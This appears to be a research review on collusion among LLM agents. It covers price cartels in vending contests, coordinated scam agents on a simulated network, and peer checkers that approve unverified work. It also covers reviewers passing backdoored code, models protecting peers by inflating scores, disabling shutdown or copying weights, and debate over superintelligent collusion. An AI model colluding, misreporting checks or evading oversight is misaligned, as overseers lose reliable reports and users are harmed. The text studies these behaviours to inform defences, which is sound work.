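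In a July 2026 contest, Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that each agent knew the others were AIs but not which models, because they used human pseudonyms. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost each agent $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Because Sol knew the lowest price its rivals had agreed to charge, it could take customers from both by charging one cent less.

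TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. The model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed setting minimum prices or dividing up the products.

Telling agents to do whatever it takes and scoring them only on their bank balance encourages misconduct. That doesn't fully explain the cartels, because agents could also do well without colluding. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation and still finished ahead of Fable 5. The Arena shows that, given a permissive goal, some models will propose and join cartels that they recognise as illegal. It is still unknown how often they would do so in a real shop with instructions to obey the law.

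### A team of agents that commits fraud

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) told agents to commit fraud, whereas nobody told the vending agents to break the law. The researchers then measured how much coordination helped the fraudsters. On a simulated social network, ten fraudsters tried to get money out of 100 ordinary users. All 110 were LLM agents, and the users had random ages and personalities. The fraudsters started with scam posts drawn from a set covering 28 types of fraud, such as fake investments, jobs and charities.

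A recommendation system chose which posts each user saw, favouring recent ones that matched the user's interests and came from accounts with many followers. A fraudster could attract a victim with a post, build trust in private messages and then ask for a money transfer. It could also recognise its accomplices' posts and plan with them in private. All the fraudsters aimed to deceive as many users as possible, but each could choose its own methods and whether to cooperate.

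Agents running DeepSeek-R1 did the most damage. They defrauded 41% of the users, and 60% of their private conversations with users ended in a payment. When the researchers stopped the agents from sharing information and planning in private, these figures fell to 17% and 35%.

The fraudsters supported each other in public as well as in private. At least one accomplice commented on 15% of DeepSeek-R1's posts, compared with about 9% for the less successful DeepSeek-V3. Among the users that DeepSeek-R1 contacted, 41% heard from two or more fraudsters, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. Comments also made posts look recent, so the recommendation system kept showing them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o wrote 193.

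Qwen-2.5-72B posted more often than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of users, so activity alone wasn't enough for fraud to succeed widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more persuasive in private than DeepSeek-R1, succeeding in 64% of conversations, yet it reached only 17% of users. Longer conversations also helped, raising DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 11% after five rounds of dialogue to 60% after 40.

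Ren and colleagues tested three defences against DeepSeek-V3, which defrauded 15% of users without any of them:

- Warning labels on scam posts and private chats reduced the share of victims to 10%.
- A monitor that read public posts and comments and banned suspicious accounts reduced it to 3%. It caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary users.
- Having all users warn each other about scams reduced it to 2%. The effect was almost as large when only half of them took part.

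The evidence for the warning labels is the weakest. In other runs with the same numbers of agents and no defence, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% to 18% of users, so a fall from 15% to 10% may be mostly chance. The paper also reports that the share of private conversations ending in fraud rose from 46% to 50% after the warnings, and presents this as a sign that the fraudsters adapted. With only about ten victims per run, one or two conversations could account for the rise.

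These agents were instructed to defraud people, so the results don't show whether agents would form a fraud ring on their own. The agents could choose to do nothing, and Llama-3.1-405B often did, but the other models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of those, refused 0.3% of the time. The percentages also can't be used to predict losses among real people, because they depend heavily on which model plays the users. Most runs used Qwen-2.5-32B. When DeepSeek-V3 played the users instead, the share deceived by DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters fell from 11% to 1%.

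## Collusion between agents that check each other's work

A company that runs many agents can't have people read everything they produce, so it may tell some agents to check the work of others. If a checker colludes with the agent it checks, the collusion harms the principal who relies on the check. Economists studied this problem long before LLM agents existed, in human organisations where foremen report on workers and auditors report on firms.

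### What an honest report costs

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The principal can't judge quality in time to base anyone's pay on it. If the principal can see every payment between the other two, the solution is to pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each reported fault.

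Paying the supervisor a fixed wage no longer ensures honest reports if the worker can secretly bribe the supervisor. A worker who would lose 10 over a fault will pay somewhat less than 10 to keep it out of the report, and the supervisor, whose wage is fixed, loses nothing by agreeing. In Tirole's example, the reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

In Tirole's 1986 version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, so the principal can prevent a cover-up by outbidding the worker. Suppose concealment is worth 10 to the worker, and a bribe loses a fifth of its value because secret payments are risky and awkward. The supervisor can then receive at most 8 from the worker, so the principal must pay at least 8 for a report of the fault. In general, if concealment is worth G and a bribe loses a fraction k of its value, the reward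 must be at least (1 − k)G.

If the supervisor finds a fault in one inspection out of ten, this reward costs the principal 0.8 per inspection on average. The principal could halve the worker's penalty and pay a reward of only 4, but the worker would then have less reason to avoid faults. Tirole concluded that the threat of coalitions limits the incentives an organisation can offer.

Later work refined both halves of this calculation. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, models the loss in transfer as depending on the stakes and the accuracy of the supervision, rather than as fixed. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, by Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), separates false reports from deals in which the supervisor stops looking. It finds that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce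 information cheaply.

Tirole expected the hidden rewards between colluding agents to be mostly non-monetary. Two agents that check each other's work can reward each other by approving it. Tirole also argued that long relationships help to enforce collusion, and used this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A principal can accidentally encourage a cover-up by rewarding agents for approving work they haven't checked.

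### When the reward conflicts with the rule

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, built a game with such a reward. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, who reused it to train agents against this behaviour, describe the course of an episode:

1. Each of two agents solves its own task, which may involve checking code for bugs, extracting records or searching data. A raw log records every tool call the agent makes.
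2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds. Each message can have at most 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, with nothing left out or summarised.
4. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's work was really correct, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work was right. It also learns which verdicts were right.
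5. Each agent writes a private reflection and keeps it in memory for later episodes.

A trajectory has ten episodes. A typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but five messages carry only about 1,000, so the complete log can't fit. Rejection is therefore the only verdict that complies with the rule.

But the work is usually correct, so an agent that rejects it usually loses points. The Qwen3.6-27B agents that Luo and colleagues ran solved 87% of their tasks. At that rate, an agent earns 8.7 points on average by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting. Accepting earns more points whatever the partner does, so agents have reason to accept work without being bribed.

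In 93.6% of trajectories across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, both agents accepted in at least one episode. Luo and colleagues used the published trajectories for 10 of the 50 task sequences to calculate how often this happened per episode. In the last column, a pair has settled into collusion if both agents accepted by the sixth episode and then kept accepting in the remaining episodes, with at most one exception.

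| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Trajectories with at least one such episode | Trajectories that settled into collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 60% |
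| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 10% |

Luo and colleagues point out that better agents have a stronger incentive to collude. If agents solved 95% of their tasks, rejecting would earn only 0.5 points. But this doesn't explain the differences between these models. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks and rarely colluded, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved slightly fewer and colluded the most.

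### Two routes into collusion

According to Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, Shi and colleagues found that collusion began in one of two ways, one of which was an explicit agreement in the pair's messages. In Cahyono's own runs of the game, a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

In other pairs, one agent privately relaxed the rule. Luo and colleagues tracked this process in Qwen3.6-27B. No agent accepted in the first episode. Agents that rejected usually learned that their verdict had been wrong, and they gave in after an average of two such corrections. The chance of giving in rose from 30% after the first correction to 83% after the third. By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted at least once.

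In the data that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents relaxed the rule in a private reflection before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting wrote such a reflection, its next verdict was to accept 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other reflections. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%. The reflections may record a change of mind without causing it, but a monitor that read them would still get a warning one episode ahead.

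Only the explicit agreements clearly involve coordination. Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive whenever both agents accept, even if each decided alone to ignore the rule. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary Qwen agent with one they had trained to keep rejecting, the ordinary agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also ordinary. Chance could easily explain that difference. At least in this model, much of what looks like collusion is probably two agents breaking the same rule for the same reason.

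### What keeps the collusion going

Cahyono asked what it takes to stop a pair that already colludes. The experiment tested three models on code-checking tasks only, with two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved a pair's full history once both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed the game from there several times, changing one thing each time. Because all versions of a pair share the same past, any difference between them must come from the change or from chance. The experiment had 15 saved histories per model and 1,325 runs in all.

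The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since none of the 45 pairs that played ten episodes without a reward colluded. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
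| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine without explanation, reward continues | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with explanation, reward continues | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections deleted, reward stops | 66% | 100% | 90% |
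| Reasons for verdicts deleted, reward stops | 26% | 99% | 100% |

**Stopping the reward.** Most pairs continued to collude after the reward ended, even when a notice at the start of every episode stated that it had ended and that the verification protocol had not changed. Only GPT-6-Luna colluded noticeably less, and its rate fell in just 8 of 15 histories, which could be chance. All nine pairs that had started with an explicit agreement, five Gemini and four DeepSeek, colluded in every episode after the notice.

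**Fining the agents.** In another version, each acceptance without the complete log drew a 10-point fine. A fine that falls only on the agent that accepts turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a success rate of 87%, agents earn 7.4 points each if both accept and 2.6 each if both reject, but an agent that rejects while its partner accepts earns 10. Two patient agents could therefore still have reason to collude, just as two sellers can have reason to keep their prices high.

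The agents probably weren't making this calculation. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate was 19% when a message explained the violation and 66% when agents saw only a lower score. The fine was the same in both cases, so the reminder of the rule changed its behaviour. The reminder had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemini, and Gemini's small decline could be due to chance.

Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, which is equivalent to replacing it with a fresh copy. With the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted, so the pair never colluded. But its experienced partner continued to accept without the log in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference. The partner's conduct did have some influence, since GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time with their old partners, and Gemini agents 100%.

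If the reward continued, replacing one agent with a fresh one only interrupted the collusion. Within five episodes, both agents had again accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether one or both agents were fresh. Using a newcomer from another model didn't prevent collusion either, which matters for using different models as checkers. Mixed pairs colluded in 69 of 90 runs when one agent was experienced, compared with 38 of 90 when both were fresh.

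There is little evidence that experienced agents corrupt newcomers, although these figures might suggest it. Only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often beside an experienced partner of the same model, 49% of the time compared with 22% in fresh pairs. In the other two models, the newcomer mostly learned from the reward at its own pace. Collusion returned sooner because one of the two agents was already accepting.

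**Wiping memory.** The agents went back to rejecting when all their memory was deleted. When Cahyono deleted only the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons the agents had given for their verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion, including all three with DeepSeek. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding when its messages were deleted. Deleting the reflections had little effect on any model, so reflections may help an agent start colluding but aren't needed to keep it colluding.

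A small trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the agents' collusion depends on remembering past rewards. After the reward stopped, the agents stopped colluding at once when they could remember only the last two episodes. When they could remember the last five, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Shi and colleagues likewise found that agents with less interaction history collude less.

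**Repairing the channel.** Finally, Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and complete logs could get through, then planted faults in one agent's work to check that they used the logs. Its partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, almost exactly as often as agents with no memory did. The fix worked immediately, and nobody had to catch the agents colluding first. But it requires an operator to know which rule is causing the problem, which will often be harder in practice than in a game built around one such rule.

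Persistence may also depend on the task. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on data searches, the notice that the reward had ended nearly stopped the collusion, leaving it in 1 of 25 episodes. Cahyono also kept only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

### Is it reasonable to waive a rule that can't work?

An employee whose boss marks every rule-abiding decision as wrong would soon conclude that the boss doesn't mean the rule literally. The agents were in a similar position. They couldn't get the log, they couldn't ask a person what to do, and they learned from feedback that a summary was usually good enough. On this view, they adapted sensibly to a badly designed task, and it is unfair to call that collusion.

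The objection leaves out that the agents could obey the rule by rejecting every time, although they couldn't also earn a good score. Their instructions were to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule came first.

Cahyono concedes much of the objection, and treats the start of the collusion as a reasonable adaptation. The problem, in Cahyono's view, is that the agents persist after they learn that the reward has stopped, or when they have a new partner. To test whether the agents were merely repeating their past behaviour, as LLMs often do, Cahyono took histories from before the collusion began, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they didn't just copy what they had done before. But the reward had favoured accepting all along, and a habit that goes against the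 reward is easier to drop than one that the reward has reinforced.

The reply is only partly convincing, because ending the reward gives an agent no new evidence about whether summaries are reliable. An agent that has learned from experience that they usually are can keep believing this without inconsistency. The stronger point against the agents is that the rule had never allowed them to rely on that belief, and the notice stated that the protocol was unchanged.

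Further experiments with ten GPT-6-Luna histories suggest that the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully said no, yet colluding agents told the truth in all 60 cases. In another experiment, an agent admitted that some of its tests had failed and asked its partner to return a favour by accepting the work, since it had accepted the partner's work earlier. This was the closest thing to a bribe in the game, and the partner accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

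Whatever the agents intended, their behaviour harms a principal who sees only the word "accept" and assumes that somebody has checked the work. In Luo and colleagues' run of Qwen3.6-27B, 10.5% of all verdicts approved incorrect work. A fairer test of the agents' motives would let them tell a person that the rule can't work.

### Reviewers that favour saboteurs and colleagues

In those games, the agents under review were mostly doing honest work. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025) instead gave agents an incentive to get code with a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, past their reviewers. Six of the seven models acted on it, while GPT-5 largely refused. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families also asked other saboteurs for reviews in 29 to 39% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. They may have been looking for lenient reviewers,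 which would solve the problem of finding partners. Since the experimenters supplied the incentive, the study shows what agents might do with a bad motive but gives little evidence of how often they would have one.

A reviewer can also protect another agent when the task gives it no incentive to do so. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave agents jobs in which doing the work properly would lead to another agent's shutdown. In one, an agent graded a year of bad financial results, and the lowest grade would lead to the shutdown of the agent responsible for them. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up the model. All eight models in the study sometimes protected their peer. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or followed instructions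 only when they expected to be watched.

Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting a peer, and that the models learned how well they had worked with the peer in the past from documents they came across. Models protected even uncooperative peers, but they protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%.

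*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a forum post, repeated the original study's main experiments with five of the models. It confirmed that the models protected their peers, and did so more often after good cooperation, but it did not confirm the original rates. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the model itself may have changed.

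The peers in these experiments did nothing to win protection, so there was no coordination and hence no collusion in the sense used here. The principal still gets a false report, as it would from a bribed supervisor, but rewarding honest reports may not help if no bribe prompted the false one. Tirole cites a similar case among people. In studies of two French state organisations, the sociologist Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers struggled to learn from the foremen what was happening on the shop floor. Loyalty between machines doesn't seem to explain the agents' behaviour either. In the replication, the four models protected a human employee who would be fired for a low score about as often as they protected an AI peer.

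## Whether differences between agents prevent collusion

Two agents that check each other's work can slip into approving everything. One possible remedy is to make the checker different from the agent it checks. It could run on another company's model, have different information, or be rewarded for finding faults. Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that such differences could prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people.

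### Drexler's argument

Drexler was answering a common belief that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, so people could never safely use them to check each other. He imagined a group of question-answering systems in which some propose answers and others criticise, audit or attack them. Any member might lie to further its own goals. The aim is to arrange the group so that people can trust its final answer without trusting any single member. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay on his newsletter, describes the task as finding conditions that make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI, and Drexler lists six such conditions.

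| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one refuses | The rest can go ahead | The scheme fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared |

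Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind would not collude, so an example of one that would does not refute him. This is a fair answer to people who think collusion is inevitable. But anyone building such a group also needs to know how likely their own arrangement is to prevent collusion.

The argument depends on developers being able to give systems different training, knowledge and roles. Critics object that the leading systems are LLMs, which learn from much the same text and so share most of their knowledge. One large model also tends to outperform a combination of smaller specialists, so diversity may reduce quality. Drexler replies that this is true of some tasks but not all, and that a system can learn to test a design without learning who else is involved. The reply is weaker for LLM agents, nearly all of which run on general-purpose models. Roles are still easy to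 vary, since a developer can reward one agent for writing a program and another for breaking it.

The systems can also work without shared memory or free communication. Each can treat every question as new, with no record of earlier ones and no access to a common clock. They then can't return favours, punish a traitor or time a joint action, so they lose what makes collusion worthwhile in a repeated game. One objection to relying on these limits is that developers put their models on the internet to make money and can't control every channel there. Another is that copies of one model may not need a channel to collude.

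### Copies that make the same choice

If one copy of an agent makes a false claim, another copy asked to check it could accept it for the same reason. That would be a shared mistake rather than collusion, but copies can also use their similarity to collude, as in the old argument that an agent should cooperate with its double.

Suppose the two sellers, who earn 10 each at the monopoly price, each believe with probability q that the other will make the same choice they do. A seller that keeps its price high expects to earn 10q, because it earns nothing if the other undercuts it. A seller that cuts its price expects to earn 20(1 − q), because it earns 20 if the other keeps its price high and nothing if both cut. Keeping the price high is better if q is above two thirds, even if the sellers meet only once and never communicate.

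Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. But safety depends on whether the copies reason this way, and nobody knows how to build a model that reliably treats its copy as an unrelated agent. Drexler proposes counting any number of copies as a single source of information. Developers can also withhold the new facts that copies would need for a joint plan, and auditors can restart a copy from a saved state and question it many times in different ways.

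### Who has to keep the secret

The most important premise is that a deceptive coalition must include everyone who could expose it. Suppose a deception fails if any one of 20 checkers reports it, and each checker has a 10% chance of doing so. The deception has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving if the checkers decide independently, but a 90% chance if they are copies that all decide alike. Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they are independent. It can even increase the risk if a few members can do serious harm without the others, because 20 members can form 1,140 different groups of three.

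Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, doubts that such independence would last. If 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he thinks it is hubris to expect incentives set up by people to make them choose betrayal. They wouldn't need similar goals to cooperate, since two systems that want entirely different things might both prefer an even chance of controlling the future to being switched off. They could also predict each other's reasoning and cooperate only with systems that would cooperate in return, which would leave people out. If they could prove to each other what they want or what their code will do, they could make binding agreements and would no longer have to detect and punish cheats, the hardest tasks for a human cartel.

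Drexler replies that this describes some imaginable systems but doesn't show that all systems would behave this way. For collusion to be inevitable, every member would need to have goals in the wider world, infer that the others exist, and join a plan that nobody had discussed with it. A system capable of these inferences should also realise that some of the others are competitors and judges, and that deceiving them is risky. Another reply is that proofs of a system's goals would also help systems that are on people's side find each other and form a coalition.

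Much of this disagreement is about whether very capable systems will have far-reaching goals of their own. Drexler pointed out that a model trained to predict text needn't have such goals. His argument is weaker for agents that pursue a goal over many steps than it was when most people used LLMs to answer questions.

Developers can also reward a system for exposing others, as Tirole's principal does by paying a supervisor more than the worker's bribe. But this works only if someone can tell whether a report is true. A very capable system might lie in ways a weaker checker could not detect, and rewarding accusations that nobody can verify will also encourage false ones. Yudkowsky also worries that systems built to catch each other's deceptions must learn to think about deception.

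The natural answer is to use critics as capable as the systems they criticise. For a few questions, people can do without a critic. If the answer is a formal proof, for instance, an ordinary program can check it, no matter how clever or dishonest the system that found it is. Even some people who find Drexler convincing think his approach needs a large, carefully designed group, and expect that two superintelligent systems would collude if they debated each other freely.

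### Agreeing without a word

Restricting communication achieves less if agents can guess what the others will do. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often both choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called choices that stand out like this focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs find them too. They asked more than 20 models the same 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models either to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to try to match a partner.

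The researchers measured agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n respondents choose option j, this is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten respondents each choose one of five options, and six choose the same option while the other four all choose another. The probability that two randomly picked respondents agree is then (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47, compared with 0.20 if everyone had chosen at random.

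The main results cover seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The models agreed with each other more than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on subtle cultural knowledge. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

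Models from one family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group, so using different families reduces agreement. But instructions can easily undo this effect. When Aharon and colleagues told the mixed group to choose the option most culturally relevant to people, it matched or beat human performance on both sets of questions.

Opposed interests didn't prevent coordination either. In another game, two players each decided which of them should get each disc on a board. If they disagreed about a disc, both lost a fifth of its value. GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices and avoided these losses about as well as a fixed rule that gave every disc to the nearer player.

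None of this was collusion, because the agents were told to coordinate or were rewarded for it, and nobody else lost. A joint deception would also be harder than matching one answer. If two agents agree on each detail of a false story half the time, and the details are independent, they will agree on all ten details of a story about once in a thousand attempts. Focal points are a more serious problem when agents only have to agree on one thing, such as a price.

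### Which differences bring prices down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a repeated pricing game to predict which differences between two sellers should affect collusion. One of these is patience, because each seller must value future profits enough to resist undercutting the other. Whether collusion holds therefore depends on the less patient seller.

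The other is information. Let C, D and P again be a seller's profit from colluding, from cheating and during the punishment, and let ρ be the probability that its rival notices a price cut. The seller keeps to the high price if its discount factor δ satisfies

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − P)].

Suppose a seller earns 10 per period by colluding, 20 by undercutting its rival, and 0 once the rival notices and retaliates. If the rival notices every cut, colluding is worthwhile only if the seller values next period's profit at least 0.50 times as much as this period's. That threshold rises to 0.67 if the rival notices half of the cuts and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. A seller that can't see its rival's prices therefore puts the collusion at risk even if it never cheats, because its rival has more reason to cheat.

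The researchers tested these predictions in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, mostly with copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their instructions, and impatient agents had 0. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The last column of the table shows where the average price fell between the competitive and monopoly prices for that number of sellers, calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

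| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise above competition | Position between competition (0) and monopoly (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| LLM agent and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| LLM agent and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
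| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 0.26 |

Patience had a large effect here, although Fish and colleagues found almost no effect when they told agents to prefer earlier profit. Their wording was mild, whereas a discount factor of 0 means ignoring the future altogether. The result fits the theory, but an agent told to think only of today's profit may also become more aggressive.

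Differences in information and in the type of program also lowered prices. The Q-learning programs had trained against copies of themselves, and their prices kept jumping, so the LLM agents never found a stable price to share with them. Prices also never settled in the market with five sellers. In both cases, the table gives the lowest price in the final period, so average prices were somewhat higher than those shown.

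The number of sellers matters less than Keppo and colleagues report. They compared every market with a competitive price of 1.47, which is correct for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. With four sellers it is about 1.33, so the 1.63 they charged was 23% above the competitive price, about the same percentage as with two sellers. Three sellers charged 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of three. Adding sellers did make it harder to settle on a price, which took 195 periods with two sellers and 542 with four.

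Using models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. This is evidence against the idea that pairing a strong model with a weak one would break up collusion.

A smaller test with GPT-5-mini casts doubt on how far these results generalise. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when one couldn't see the other's prices, but both were still above the monopoly price. Under the demand formula, two sellers charging 2.00 would each earn about 40% more than two charging 2.31, so the difference in patience may have made the cartel more profitable.

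Two impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, close to the cost of the product, and gave up most of the profit they could have made by competing normally. Two patient agents told to avoid collusion did much the same, charging 1.04. These agents seem to respond strongly to the general tone of their instructions, so it is risky to treat them as the calculating sellers the theory assumes.

### Markets that mix four companies' models

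Most of the agents in those experiments ran on the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested sellers that used models from different companies. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating, and each could see everyone's prices from the previous 20 periods. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each from its provider's cheapest tier, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran every combination of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

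| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 |
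| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Mixing models made no clear difference to profits on average. The profit gain was 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Which models were mixed mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then nearly stopped changing them. Because Gemini started and settled at higher prices, it tended to raise prices across the whole market. DeepSeek sellers, which usually undercut each other in markets without other models, earned close to monopoly profits in markets with Gemini.

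The evidence that particular pairings have these effects is suggestive at best. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the six two-model markets differed reliably from what its two models did in single-model markets. The market with one of each model was less collusive than the average single-model market, but after correction this difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

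An unpredictable seller can prevent a stable agreement without making the market competitive. GPT-5 nano sellers kept adjusting to each other and often drifted far above the monopoly price, where so many buyers left that profits collapsed. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with at least one GPT seller, compared with 102 of 120 runs without one. Yet buyers in the market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers paid an average of 2.06, as much as they would have paid a monopolist.

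Other evidence suggests that using models from different companies gives only weak protection against collusion. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar collusion in same-model and mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of different models also resumed colluding in Cahyono's checking game. Field evidence on differences between sellers is mixed. Profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both firms in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. But Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for everyone when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology.

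### Unequal shares inside a coalition

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price up and DeepSeek got most of the benefit. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. DeepSeek's profit gain was much higher than in markets where it faced only copies of itself, while Gemini's was slightly lower.

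According to the demand formula, a Gemini seller would have earned about 12% more by cutting its price to 1.79 if the others had kept theirs. But after period 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next period only 22% of the time. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which a leader keeps the price high while followers charge slightly less and take its customers.

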